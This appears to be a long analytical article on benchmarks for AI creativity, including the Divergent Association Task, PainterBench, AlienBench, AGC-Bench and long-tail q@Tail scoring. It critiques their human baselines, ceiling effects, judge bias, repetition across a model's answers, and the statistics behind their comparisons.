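In the first two samples, the top half of people would average about 84 and 86, and GPT-5.4 scores well above both. The top tenth would average about 90 in one sample and 92 in the other, and GPT-5.4 scores between the two. The finding that models trail the top half of people therefore looks out of date, and the gap to the top tenth has mostly closed.

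Schapiro and colleagues' prompt left out the rule against technical terms, which may have helped the newer models. GPT-5.4 put *quasar* in nearly all its lists, and a strict examiner might have rejected the word under the original rules. Set-up can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4-turbo did much worse than GPT-4 in the 100,000-person study but scored 87.9 in Schapiro and colleagues' study. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 88.5 and beat the much larger GPT-4.1.

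Zhuo and colleagues gave the test to 35 models ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The sizes of the closed models are estimates. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The researchers suggest that the supply of training text may be running out, or that training models to be helpful may restrict their answers. A ceiling on the test's scores would also make the gains shrink.

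### Distance without creativity

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that outscores nearly everyone on the DAT. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun that is least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, against 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. The gap to people is approximate, because the program's and the models' scores are averages over three sets of word vectors, while the human score uses GloVe alone. The program doesn't express ideas or assess whether the words are interesting, yet its scores are among the highest recorded. This suggests that the DAT does not measure creativity at the top of its range.

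A language model can't look up the scoring vectors when it answers, but it could have memorized a list of distant words or learned something like the program's method during training. *CreativityNeuro* raises DAT scores by adjusting a model's weights. The DAT can still be useful for people, who can't search 42,000 nouns in their heads, but a model's score above the human range could come from a method that no person uses and that has little value outside the test.

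The DAT also tests originality without effectiveness, because the unrelated words don't have to serve any purpose. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, propose a conditional version that supplies a cue word. For *rock*, a test-taker might answer *guitar*, *geology* and *cradle*, which are far from one another in meaning but all connected to the cue. Smaller model families often scored highest for creativity on this version, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel words.

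### Whether the score predicts other creative work

Even in people, the evidence that the DAT predicts creative achievement is indirect. Schapiro and colleagues report that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the alternative uses task. Those scores correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievement, and so account for about 4% of the variation in it.

For models, they correlated DAT scores with scores on seven benchmarks of creative output. They also checked whether the DAT measured anything beyond general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, to predict its creative score, then correlated the DAT with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The table gives both correlations for the DAT, with an asterisk marking those that are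 statistically significant.

| Creative output | Plain correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, by users' votes on Arena | 0.49* | 0.39* |
| Writing, compared by an AI judge | 0.76* | 0.53* |
| Short stories with required elements, scored by AI judges | 0.61* | 0.68* |
| Combining unrelated concepts | 0.69* | 0.32 |
| Scientific ideas | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Variety of answers to the same request (first benchmark) | 0.30 | −0.01 |
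| Variety of answers to the same request (second benchmark) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The results for writing are better than one would expect from the simple program. The correlations in the second column also have an upper limit, which makes some of them more impressive. If a benchmark correlates with general ability at $R$, even a test that predicted the benchmark perfectly would correlate at only $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ with the part that general ability doesn't explain. For Arena, $R$ is 0.87, so the limit is 0.49. The DAT was the only one of the study's four main tests that still significantly predicted all three writing benchmarks after the correction. The conditional version, which should be more valid because it requires relevance, predicted none of them.

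These correlations cover models ranging from tiny to leading. A test can rank such a pool fairly well and still be uninformative about the few at the top, just as height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professionals. The three writing benchmarks compare models only with other models, and AI judges score two of them. The correlations therefore don't show that a model that outscores nearly all people on the DAT also writes better than they do.

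Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared writing by people and models, again using distances between word vectors to measure how widely the ideas in a text range. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on haikus, film synopses and very short stories, but human haikus and synopses scored higher than either model's. The human haikus may have scored higher partly because they strayed from nature, the form's traditional subject. A text can also be highly original while using closely related words, so this result only weakly supports the DAT.

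The DAT did not predict variety at all. A high-scoring model can list words with widely different meanings, then repeat much the same list the next time. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern *jagged creativity*. They distinguish point creativity, which is producing one answer that connects distant concepts, from distributional creativity, which is producing different answers when asked repeatedly.

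PACE, a related test, has a better top human group for comparison. The test-taker starts from a seed word and builds chains of 20 words, each prompted by the one before, and the score reflects how far the chains wander. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and with professional actors. The leading models of early 2025 matched the general sample, but the actors were clearly ahead. The best human score was 0.850 and the best model score was 0.825. The actors were chosen for their profession, not their test scores, so luck doesn't inflate their average as it does for the top tenth on the DAT. However, acting is not the same as creativity, and the models are now well out of date.

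### PainterBench: original drawings that are hard to recognise

Drawing tests return to human judges, and they can measure whether a picture is recognizable as well as whether it is unusual. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) adapted a task in which people turn a fragment of a shape into the most original drawing they can think of. A model draws by calling simple tools for lines, circles and so on, sees the canvas after each turn, and decides when it has finished. Fourteen models each drew from 30 starting shapes five times, producing 2,100 drawings. Twelve online raters judged each drawing for creativity and recognizability without being told that machines had made any of them. Raters also judged 300 human drawings from an earlier collection.

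The average model drawing reached the 83rd percentile of the human drawings for creativity but only the 36th for recognizability. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender interpret this as an advantage in originality and a shortfall in effectiveness. The shortfall seems to come partly from what the models try to draw. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna which object to draw, the recognizability of its drawings rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the human average of 0.53.

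The average drawing by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at the 99.7th percentile for creativity and the 80th for recognizability. Only one of the 300 human drawings was rated above Astra's average for creativity. By the method in the previous section, up to 1.6% of comparable human drawings could still be better, so the result falls just short of establishing the 99th percentile. Astra averaged 3.95 out of 5, while people averaged 2.39. A system that drew more creatively than Astra could therefore still score higher on PainterBench, as long as the raters recognized the improvement.

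The percentiles make the human baseline look stronger than it is. People and models started from different shapes, because the researchers made new ones for the models. The 300 human drawings came from a general collection, so they are little evidence of what professional illustrators would have done. Individual raters agreed only slightly about creativity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Averaging twelve raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.80, which is high enough to compare models.

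PainterBench also shows that an automatic scorer calibrated on human work can fail on work that doesn't look human. AuDrA, a program trained on human drawings, predicts human ratings of those drawings well, with a correlation of 0.80. On the models' drawings, its scores mostly followed the amount of ink, with a correlation of 0.86. AuDrA gave its highest score to Claude Opus 5, which covered its pictures with rain, hatching and other texture and used more than three times as much ink as people did. Human raters ranked Opus 5 eighth of the 14 models.

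### AlienBench: counting departures from life on Earth

In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward introduced a task in which people imagine an animal from another planet. Most of them, including professional science-fiction writers, invent something with legs, eyes and matching left and right sides. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) turns this task into a test for language models. Three AI judges check ten features of each description, such as movement, metabolism and reproduction, and award a point for each feature that differs in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature that rolls gets a point for movement, but one with six legs doesn't, because it still walks. The judges agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91.

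One hundred online workers averaged 1.93 points out of 10. Ten models given the same short prompt all averaged higher, from 2.16 to 6.88. The lowest model score, from GPT-6 Luna, is not clearly better than the human average because it falls within that average's 95% interval of 1.57 to 2.31.

The other models' lead is hard to interpret because the test scores any unmentioned feature as zero. A vivid paragraph about how a creature hunts earns nothing for metabolism or reproduction. Models can write long answers without effort, while the workers, whose median time was 11 minutes, had a financial reason to finish quickly. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen accept that the score mixes originality with the amount of detail, and they don't regard their sample as a final human baseline. A fairer comparison would fix the length or ask everyone about all ten features.

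Rewording the prompt also changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points, about as much as the gap between people and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3.07. When the prompt asked for a creature as different from any on Earth as possible, all ten models averaged between 8.68 and 9.87, close enough to the maximum to create a ceiling effect. No people received that prompt, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have scored near the maximum.

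High scores don't necessarily mean good ideas. Ministral 3 14B, a small model that anyone can download, had the best overall score, 6.55, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 5.14 and GPT-6 Astra with 4.36. A creature can differ from Earth life on all ten features and still make no biological sense. Models are also trained on decades of science fiction, and the judges don't check whether a creature resembles one in an existing story.

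### One answer from each person, many from one model

All these studies compare many people, who usually give one answer each, with a few models that give dozens or hundreds. A percentile rank for a model's average answer is useful to someone who plans to ask once. It is little help in judging the model's best work or predicting what happens when thousands of people ask the same question.

Choosing the model's best answer would bias the comparison the other way, in the model's favor. Suppose a model's answers are as good and as varied as those of a random crowd of people. On average, the best of $n$ answers from the model will beat a share $n/(n+1)$ of single human answers. The best of 99 would be at the 99th percentile, even though the model is no better than the crowd. A fair comparison would match the model's best answer out of 99 with a person's best out of 99, though a person needs much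 longer to produce 99 answers.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models the DAT and the alternative uses task repeatedly to see how much each model's answers varied. On the alternative uses task, every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. This can happen if the models' answers are slightly better than people's on average but vary much less. For example, a mean 0.3 standard deviations above the human mean, with about a third of the human spread, would produce roughly this result. The same model with the same prompt could still give anything from a below-average answer to an original one, so if a study takes only one answer from each model, its ranking may be due to luck.

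GPT-5.4 shows similar consistency on the DAT at a much higher level. The standard error of its average implies that its 120 scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, less than a third of the human figure. Its words also varied little. At the lowest temperature, *quasar* appeared in 39 of its 40 lists, and the 40 lists contained 98 different words out of a possible 400. Cohere's Command R+, an older model that scored 87.7, used 351 different words. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 84.0 while giving nearly the same list each time, with only 13 different words in 40 lists.

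People repeat one another far less than the models repeat themselves. In the 100,000-person study, the most common human word, *car*, appeared in 1.4% of lists. GPT-4 used *microscope* in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo used *ocean* in more than 90%. Raising the temperature reduced GPT-4's repetition, but GPT-5.4 still used *quasar* in all 40 lists at the highest setting.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to cause much of the repetition across lists. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the training had made the models more creative.

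Models also repeat themselves when they draw. GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in the titles of 61% of its PainterBench drawings, Mistral Large 3 drew a robot half the time, and GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 24% of its attempts. Raters saw each drawing separately, so they couldn't mark one down for repeating another.

Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how surprising the one-word answers of 105 models were, given what the other models had said. An answer given by a share $p$ of the models scores $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer given by half of them scores 1 bit and an answer given by an eighth scores 3. Leading American models averaged 1.54 bits, equivalent to giving an answer that about a third of the models give. GPT-6 models scored between 1.37 and 1.60. Of the 105 models, 27 never gave an answer that no other model gave.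 Small open models were more distinctive, at 2.33 bits, but an unusual answer can also be a bad one, and the census did not measure quality.

Researchers can measure this repetition by scoring sets of answers as well as single ones. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares the spread of people's and models' answers to open-ended tasks, including uses for a rope. It puts each proposed use into the same sentence template before measuring distances, so differences in formatting don't count as variety. To test for superhuman divergent thinking, researchers could invite the highest-scoring people back to write forty more lists each, under the same rules as the model, and compare each person's set of lists with the model's. This would remove the luck from the human scores, and a model that repeated one excellent list would get credit for it only once.

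## Pooling and filtering existing creativity tests

Two projects from 2026 reuse existing creativity tests. AGC-Bench, released in July, pools 67 text datasets into a single score. Long-tail scoring, published in October, discards most of a benchmark and keeps the prompts least like ordinary text. Both were designed to rank models, but AGC-Bench also includes a human comparison on a separate set of five tasks.

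### How AGC-Bench combines 67 datasets

AGC stands for artificial general creativity. The developers screened 3,101 papers on AI creativity, identified 497 benchmarks and narrowed them to 327 candidates that a program could run. An AI coding agent converted the candidates to a common format, and four team members checked its work. The agent's most common mistake was to invent a scoring rule when the original paper described one vaguely. Seventy-eight datasets remained, and the main score uses the 67 that contain only text.

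The datasets fall into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humor. The tasks include explaining how to realign a stuck metal drawer with objects such as a coaster, a paint roller and a pair of pajamas, and making a single funny observation about daily life. The collection also includes the DAT.

Fixed formulas score the answers in 58 of the 78 datasets, AI judges score them in 19, and a measure of semantic distance is used in one. Some of the formulas, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They come from machine translation and summarization, where staying close to the reference is usually a good sign. But a brilliant creative answer that looks nothing like the reference gets a low score, so datasets scored this way can't be used to identify work that is better than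 their reference answers.

Because the datasets use different scales, the developers convert each mark to a standardized score,

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s},$$

where $x$ is the model's mark, $\bar{x}$ is the average for all 83 models, and $s$ is their standard deviation. A model's overall score is the average of its $z$-scores. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both with 0.74, and GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 0.71. The order at the top is fragile. If the developers had used each model's median instead of its average, GPT-5.4 would have beaten Opus 4.7 by 0.93 to 0.88.

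A score of 0.80 means that Opus 4.7 was, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the other models in the study. If ten stronger models were added, its score would fall even though its answers hadn't changed. The 83 models came out between 2024 and early 2026, and stronger ones have been released since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both took the alien-creature test described earlier.

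The overall score seems to have a ceiling because the marks that go into it do, although the developers compare it to an Arena rating and say that it has no theoretical ceiling. Suppose the models average 80% on a dataset, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A perfect mark then gives a $z$-score of 2, and no system can score higher, however creative it is. Standardizing also gives a saturated dataset as much weight as a demanding one. If every model scores between 95% and 99%, dividing by the tiny standard deviation $s$ turns a one-point difference, which may be luck, into a large gap.

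### Correcting for lenient and severe judges

Three AI judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini) marked the answers in datasets that have no scoring formula. Two of the three rated each answer, which produced about 183,000 ratings of 92,000 answers. Some judges give higher marks than others, so an answer's raw mark depends partly on which two rated it.

The correction applies item response theory, with the answer in place of the test-taker and the judge in place of the question:

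$$P(\text{judge } r \text{ gives at least } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_r(\theta-b_{r,k})}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $a_r$ is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and $b_{r,k}$ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a mark of $k$ or higher. A lenient judge has low values of $b$. The developers estimated each judge's overall severity at 0.04 for Gemini, −0.46 for Grok and −0.90 for GPT-4.1 mini. If these were the values of $b$ for a given mark and $a$ were 1, an answer of average quality ($\theta=0$) would have a 49% chance of getting at least that mark from Gemini and 71% from GPT-4.1 mini.

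The correction hardly changed the ranking, which correlated at 0.95 with one based on a single judge's uncorrected marks. This makes sense because a judge who is generous to every model doesn't favor any of them. Shared taste is a more serious problem, and this method can't detect it. If all three judges like a certain polished style, the formula will count that style as quality.

There is some evidence of such a bias. AGC-Judge, an open model trained to reproduce the corrected ratings, was tested on 718 short stories from an older study. Human raters had scored the stories by people and by GPT-4 almost equally, at 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. AGC-Judge scored the GPT-4 stories 0.51 points higher than the human ones. The older study's own AI judge had scored them 0.83 points higher, so AGC-Judge reduces the bias but does not remove it.

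The three judges are also small, cheap models. GPT-4.1, the full-size version of the judge GPT-4.1 mini, came 23rd on AGC-Bench, so at least one judge was scoring many models that were probably more creative than it was. The judges' agreement varied widely by task, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on one creative-writing benchmark and only 0.30 on the funny observations.

### One factor across six domains

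A factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When the developers ran one on the six domains, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance among the 83 models. This percentage is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 4.89, divided by six. If every pair of domains had the same correlation $r$, this eigenvalue would be $1+5r$, so the average correlation between domains is about 0.78.

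The developers interpret the factor as general creativity, by analogy with general intelligence in people, but ordinary benchmarks produce factors of similar size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. In people, the general factor typically explains 40–60%.

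Krakauer attributes the high figures for models to how they are developed. Developers build each model to beat the previous one and train their models on much the same text, so early models do badly on all kinds of tests and later ones do well. Almost any collection of tests will then produce a large general factor. Among four models from the period when companies began training models to reason at length, the share fell to 64%, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

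A factor found across weak and strong models is weak evidence about the strongest, as are the DAT's correlations with writing. If the top models vary only a third as much in one domain as all 83 do, and the relationship between the domains is otherwise unchanged, a correlation of 0.78 across all 83 falls to about 0.38 among the top models. The AGC-Bench results look consistent with this, since Kimi K2.5 led in problem solving without reaching the top five in any other domain, and Gemma 4 31B reached the top five in three domains but came ninth overall.

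The large factor seems to contradict CreativityPrism, in which Hou and colleagues found only weak correlations between domains. Averaging could account for much of the difference. AGC-Bench has about eleven text datasets per domain and averages them before it calculates correlations, while Hou and colleagues correlated 17 single measures. If any two datasets correlate at $r$, the averages of two groups of $n$ datasets correlate at

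$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $n=11$ and $r=0.25$, this is 0.79, almost exactly what AGC-Bench shows. Its domains could therefore look nearly interchangeable even if most individual tests were only loosely related.

Novelty was the exception in CreativityPrism, where some measures of it correlated negatively with each other, as low as −0.25. Hou and colleagues point out that the tests measure novelty against different things, such as earlier human writing, known solutions to a coding problem or common associations. Schapiro and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro tended to give less varied answers to the same request, with correlations of −0.59 and −0.32 on two benchmarks. A single creativity score would hide this trade-off between ability and variety.

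### Whether the factor is separate from general ability

AGC-Bench scores correlate at 0.55 with performance on letter-string puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. The developers conclude that creativity is related to intelligence but separable from it. When they removed the part of each domain score that the letter-string puzzles predicted, one factor still explained 76.8% of the variance.

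Those are two of the weaker correlations in their results. The overall score correlates at 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. It correlates at 0.85 with MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, though only 35 models had taken that test. Measurement error alone would keep these correlations below 1. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, should correlate at only about 0.8. Removing the Intelligence Index would have been a much tougher check than removing the letter puzzles.

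The developers also tested whether their measurements respond specifically to creativity. They told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective" on the five tasks from the human comparison. The creative instruction raised scores by an average of 1.40 standard deviations of the change across models. Turning on reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34 standard deviations, measured the same way. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 92% of models would score higher with the creative instruction and 63% with reasoning.

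This shows that the scores respond to the instruction, but the result is less impressive than it seems because the scores reward unusual and varied wording, which a model is likely to produce when told to be creative. The developers say quality didn't suffer, because 99.4% of the answers passed a check by three AI judges. That check removes only off-topic or empty answers, so a bad story would pass.

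### The comparison with 201 people

The developers recruited 224 people for the human comparison and kept the 201 who gave valid answers. These people and 80 models did the same five tasks: finding unusual uses for an object, proposing scientific ideas, solving design problems, completing metaphors, and writing a short story. The best person scored 0.65, and the best model, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, scored 0.53.

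For this comparison, a program measured the novelty and diversity of the answers from embeddings, which are vectors like those used to score the DAT, and adjusted for length. No person rated the answers, and the doubts about semantic distance described in the previous section apply to these scores too. Asked for uses for a brick, the top-ranked person suggested a paperweight, a door stop and a visual aid for explaining to one's parents why their old phone won't activate. Kimi suggested a gavel for muting everyone in a video call, and a foil-wrapped brick that hangs from the ceiling as an asteroid. A reader could easily prefer Kimi's list.

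Differences in how the models rank are another reason for doubt. Ministral 8B, a small open model, ranked 69th of the 80 models on the main benchmark but third on the human tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the main benchmark and last on the human tasks. The two rankings correlate at 0.56, so people were not really being compared with the models that AGC-Bench ranks as most creative.

The gap of 0.12 between the best person and the best model could also easily be due to luck. Internal consistency, a form of reliability based on how well results on the five tasks agree, was 0.42 for people and 0.64 for models. If both groups average about zero, correcting for luck in the same way as for the top tenth on the DAT lowers the person's score from 0.65 to 0.27 and the model's from 0.53 to 0.34, which puts the model ahead. The developers also play down the person's lead. People made up about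 as large a share of the top 30 as of the whole sample, which suggests that the two groups were about level near the top.

With AGC-Judge as the scorer, the models' answers averaged 33.5 on a scale from 10 to 50, and the people's averaged 22.1. When the developers gave the judge a warning about its bias and identified the human answers, the models averaged 31.5 and the people 24.1. The ranking of people and models therefore depends on which automatic scorer is used, and neither has been shown to be fair to both groups. Blind human ratings of the same answers would be a much better basis for the comparison.

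### Long-tail scoring and q@Tail

In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 papers and found that creativity benchmarks push models away from ordinary answers in three ways. Test makers pick rare prompts, ask outright for something creative, or add restrictions, such as a story that must take place in a coastal town and include flashbacks. They argue that all three methods test how well a model performs where prompts or answers are uncommon.

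To define "uncommon", they use a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each prompt and answer in some chosen body of text. It splits into two parts,

$$P_{\text{ref}}(x,y)=P_{\text{ref}}(x)\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The long tail contains the pairs with low probability, either because the prompt is rare or because the answer is rare for that prompt.

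Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of four-word sequences in a prompt that never occur in the Pile, a large collection of text from 2020. They also average this share over the answers from all the models in the study. The novelty of the prompt, $S(x)$, is the geometric mean of the two numbers. If 90% of the sequences in a prompt are new and an average of 40% of those in the answers are, then $S=\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$.

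Creativity is then novelty times quality. For a benchmark with $N$ prompts, a model's score is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(x_i)\,q(x_i),$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the average quality of its answers to prompt $i$, from 0 to 1. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, with novelty 0.2 and 0.8. Model A's quality is 0.9 on the ordinary prompt and 0.5 on the unusual one, while model B's is 0.8 and 0.6. Both average 0.7, but their creativity scores differ:

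$$C_A=\frac{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5}{2}=0.29,\qquad C_B=\frac{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.6}{2}=0.32.$$

B wins because its advantage is on the unusual prompt, where each point of quality counts four times as much.

Wang and colleagues show that the same score can be written as an integral over novelty thresholds,

$$C=\int_0^1 H(t)\,A(t)\,dt,$$

where $H(t)$ is the share of prompts with novelty of at least $t$, and $A(t)$ is the model's average quality on those prompts. In the example, both prompts count up to a threshold of 0.2, and only the unusual one counts from 0.2 to 0.8. Model A's score is therefore $0.2\times1\times0.7+0.6\times0.5\times0.5$, which is again 0.29. The integral suggests a shortcut. A researcher can pick one high threshold and report the average quality above it. Wang and colleagues call this measure q@Tail($\alpha$), where $\alpha$ is the share of prompts kept. With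 $\alpha=50\%$, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6.

This approach gives every model the same novelty value for a given prompt, so a model that gives a competent but predictable answer to a strange request gets full credit for the strangeness. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, 2025) had earlier avoided this problem by scoring each text on its own novelty and quality and combining the two with a harmonic mean, so a predictable text scored low however good it was.

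Wang and colleagues acknowledge that q@Tail measures only quality once the prompts have been chosen. A model can therefore score as more creative while its answers become less novel, as happened in one of their experiments. They tried ten ways of making four small models more creative, and only min-*p* sampling, which stops a model from choosing very unlikely words, improved q@Tail. It raised tail quality from 0.474 to 0.558 but lowered the overall novelty of the answers from 0.447 to 0.374.

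### Agreement with human rankings

Wang and colleagues tested 26 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks of writing, mathematics and question answering. To test whether unusual prompts reveal creativity better, they sorted a benchmark's prompts into five bins by novelty, ranked the models on each bin, and compared each ranking with Arena's creative-writing ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the results for a set of creative-writing prompts and for GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

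| Novelty of prompts | Arena-Hard Creative Writing | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 (lowest) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bin 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Bin 3 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Bin 4 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Bin 5 (highest) | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A tau of 0.39 means the two rankings put about 70% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 53% for a tau of 0.06. Agreement is higher in the last two bins of both benchmarks, and the pattern persists with ten bins. But only 18 of the 26 models have an Arena creative-writing rating. With 18 models, the tau between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.33 could easily be chance.

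On six other benchmarks, agreement rose from the first bin to the last on three, stayed level on one and fell slightly on two. Across whole writing benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between novelty and agreement with Arena, which is not statistically significant. BookMIA, a fairly ordinary benchmark by their measure, agreed with Arena better than the most unusual one did (0.50 against 0.37). The relationship between novelty and agreement disappeared when they replaced the four-word sequences with a language model's estimate of how surprising a text is.

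The GPQA result is the strangest, because it is hard to see why unusual science questions would reveal which models write the best stories. General ability is a simpler explanation. Arena's creative-writing ranking, the human reference, correlates at 0.94 with its overall ranking, so it mostly reflects how good ordinary users think the models are in general. Wang and colleagues accept this explanation and don't claim that their measure separates creativity from ability.

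Both halves of the creativity score have problems. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers marked which expressions in human and AI text were creative. They rejected about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for new word sequences. A sequence can be new because it is clumsy or contains an unusual name.

To measure quality, Wang and colleagues used exact answers in mathematics and question answering, but for writing they relied on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model (a program trained to predict which text people will prefer). In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), four older reward models, two of them from the Skywork family, judged pairs of creative texts matched for length and correctness. They agreed with trained annotators on 52.7% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% in English. The newer Skywork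 model may be better than its predecessors, but without evidence that it recognizes good writing, a high q@Tail score in writing means little.

### Whether either method finds harder questions

Pooling doesn't create harder prompts. AGC-Bench takes all its prompts from published datasets, which later models may have trained on. Some newer benchmarks would add little to the pool because models already score close to 100% on them. On *NC Bench*, a set of writing and editing tasks from the writing-software company Novelcrafter, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 96.43% and Gemini 4 Neon scores 96.39%.

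Filtering for novelty isn't a reliable way to find hard prompts either. Wang and colleagues took the most novel fifth of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems that experts had graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. These problems had an average difficulty of 2.38, compared with 2.94 for a random fifth, and a third of them came from the easiest level. In a set of English reading tests, the novel questions were somewhat harder than average. On two other benchmarks, the novel prompts overlapped with the hard ones about as often as chance would predict. These results support Wang and colleagues' claim that creativity and difficulty are different things. They also mean that a system could score very well on q@Tail by answering strange but easy questions.

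The most novel prompts may also be worse for separating models. Wang and colleagues suggest that models' scores sometimes bunch together on these prompts, which would explain why agreement with Arena often peaks before the last bin. The novelty measure also barely distinguishes unusual prompts from extraordinary ones. In the Arena-Hard table, average novelty is 0.992 in the fourth bin and 0.998 in the fifth, so nearly every four-word sequence in both is absent from the Pile.

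Keeping fewer prompts also makes the results noisier. One bin of GPQA-Diamond contains about 25 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a 95% margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, which is far too wide to separate two leading systems. The study also didn't include the strongest systems (the best-placed of its 26 models was 26th in Arena's creative-writing ranking), so the results don't show whether the method would still work for them.

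The two methods could be more useful together. AGC-Bench includes 83 models' scores on individual prompts, so researchers could estimate each prompt's difficulty with item response theory, keep those that are hard for the best models, and then filter for novelty. They would have to check the selected prompts by hand, because a prompt can look hard when the judge is wrong or the reference answer is poor. They would also need to give the same prompts to professional writers and designers, since neither study did so and the 201 volunteers answered a different set.

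Such a selection would still stop being useful once systems had mastered every prompt in the pool. *CreativeBench* (2026) describes a program that generates new coding challenges. It runs each solution to check that it works, then scores it by multiplying quality by novelty. Larger models gave more correct but less divergent solutions, which the researchers call "convergence-by-scaling". A stronger model could therefore make fewer mistakes on a test like this without becoming more creative.

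## Creative work ranked by professionals and general readers

AGC-Bench and long-tail scoring use formulas and other models to judge creativity. Asking people, ideally those who do creative work for a living, is more expensive. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people, nearly all of them strategists, marketers, copywriters or others in the industry, to compare marketing ideas from 16 language models.

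The briefs covered 100 brands, from Nike to UNICEF. Each required an insight of under ten words, a campaign idea of under 50 words, or a "wild" idea that no traditional agency would dare to present. The professionals saw two answers without the models' names and picked the one they preferred. Bhat and colleagues gave them no definition of creativity.

### The cost of detecting a small preference

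In a Bradley-Terry ranking based on 11,012 votes, DeepSeek Chat came first, with a strength of 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came last, with −0.27. The gap of 0.45 means that professionals would choose the top model's idea over the bottom model's about 61% of the time.

Small preferences take many votes to detect. With the usual 80% power and 5% threshold, the number of comparisons needed to tell a win rate $p$ from an even split is about

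$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{(p-0.5)^2}=\frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

Detecting a 61% win rate takes about 160 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so the average pair was compared only 92 times, too few to detect even a 61% preference from the pair's own votes. The Bradley-Terry method does better because it also uses each model's results against all the others. If every vote picked a winner and the pairings were even, the margin of error on the gap between two models' scores would be about ±0.14, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. The benchmark can therefore separate the best model from the worst, but not most of the models in between.

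It also can't show how any model compares with a good human copywriter, because all the ideas came from models. Agencies have plenty of unused ideas from old pitches, and adding some would place human copywriters on the same scale as the models.

### Similar models or inconsistent judges

A narrow spread may mean that the models produce ideas of similar quality, or that the judges disagree about which ideas are good.

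A win rate alone doesn't show how often judges agree. If each judge independently has a 61% chance of picking model A over model B on every brief, two judges who see the same pair of ideas will agree only $0.61^2+0.39^2$, or 52%, of the time, which is barely better than chance. If instead A has the better idea on 61% of briefs, B has the better idea on the rest, and every judge can tell which is better, the judges will always agree. Both cases produce the same Bradley-Terry gap of 0.45, but the second panel could reliably recognize a much better system and the first might not. To find out which kind of panel they have, researchers need several judges to vote on the same pairs.

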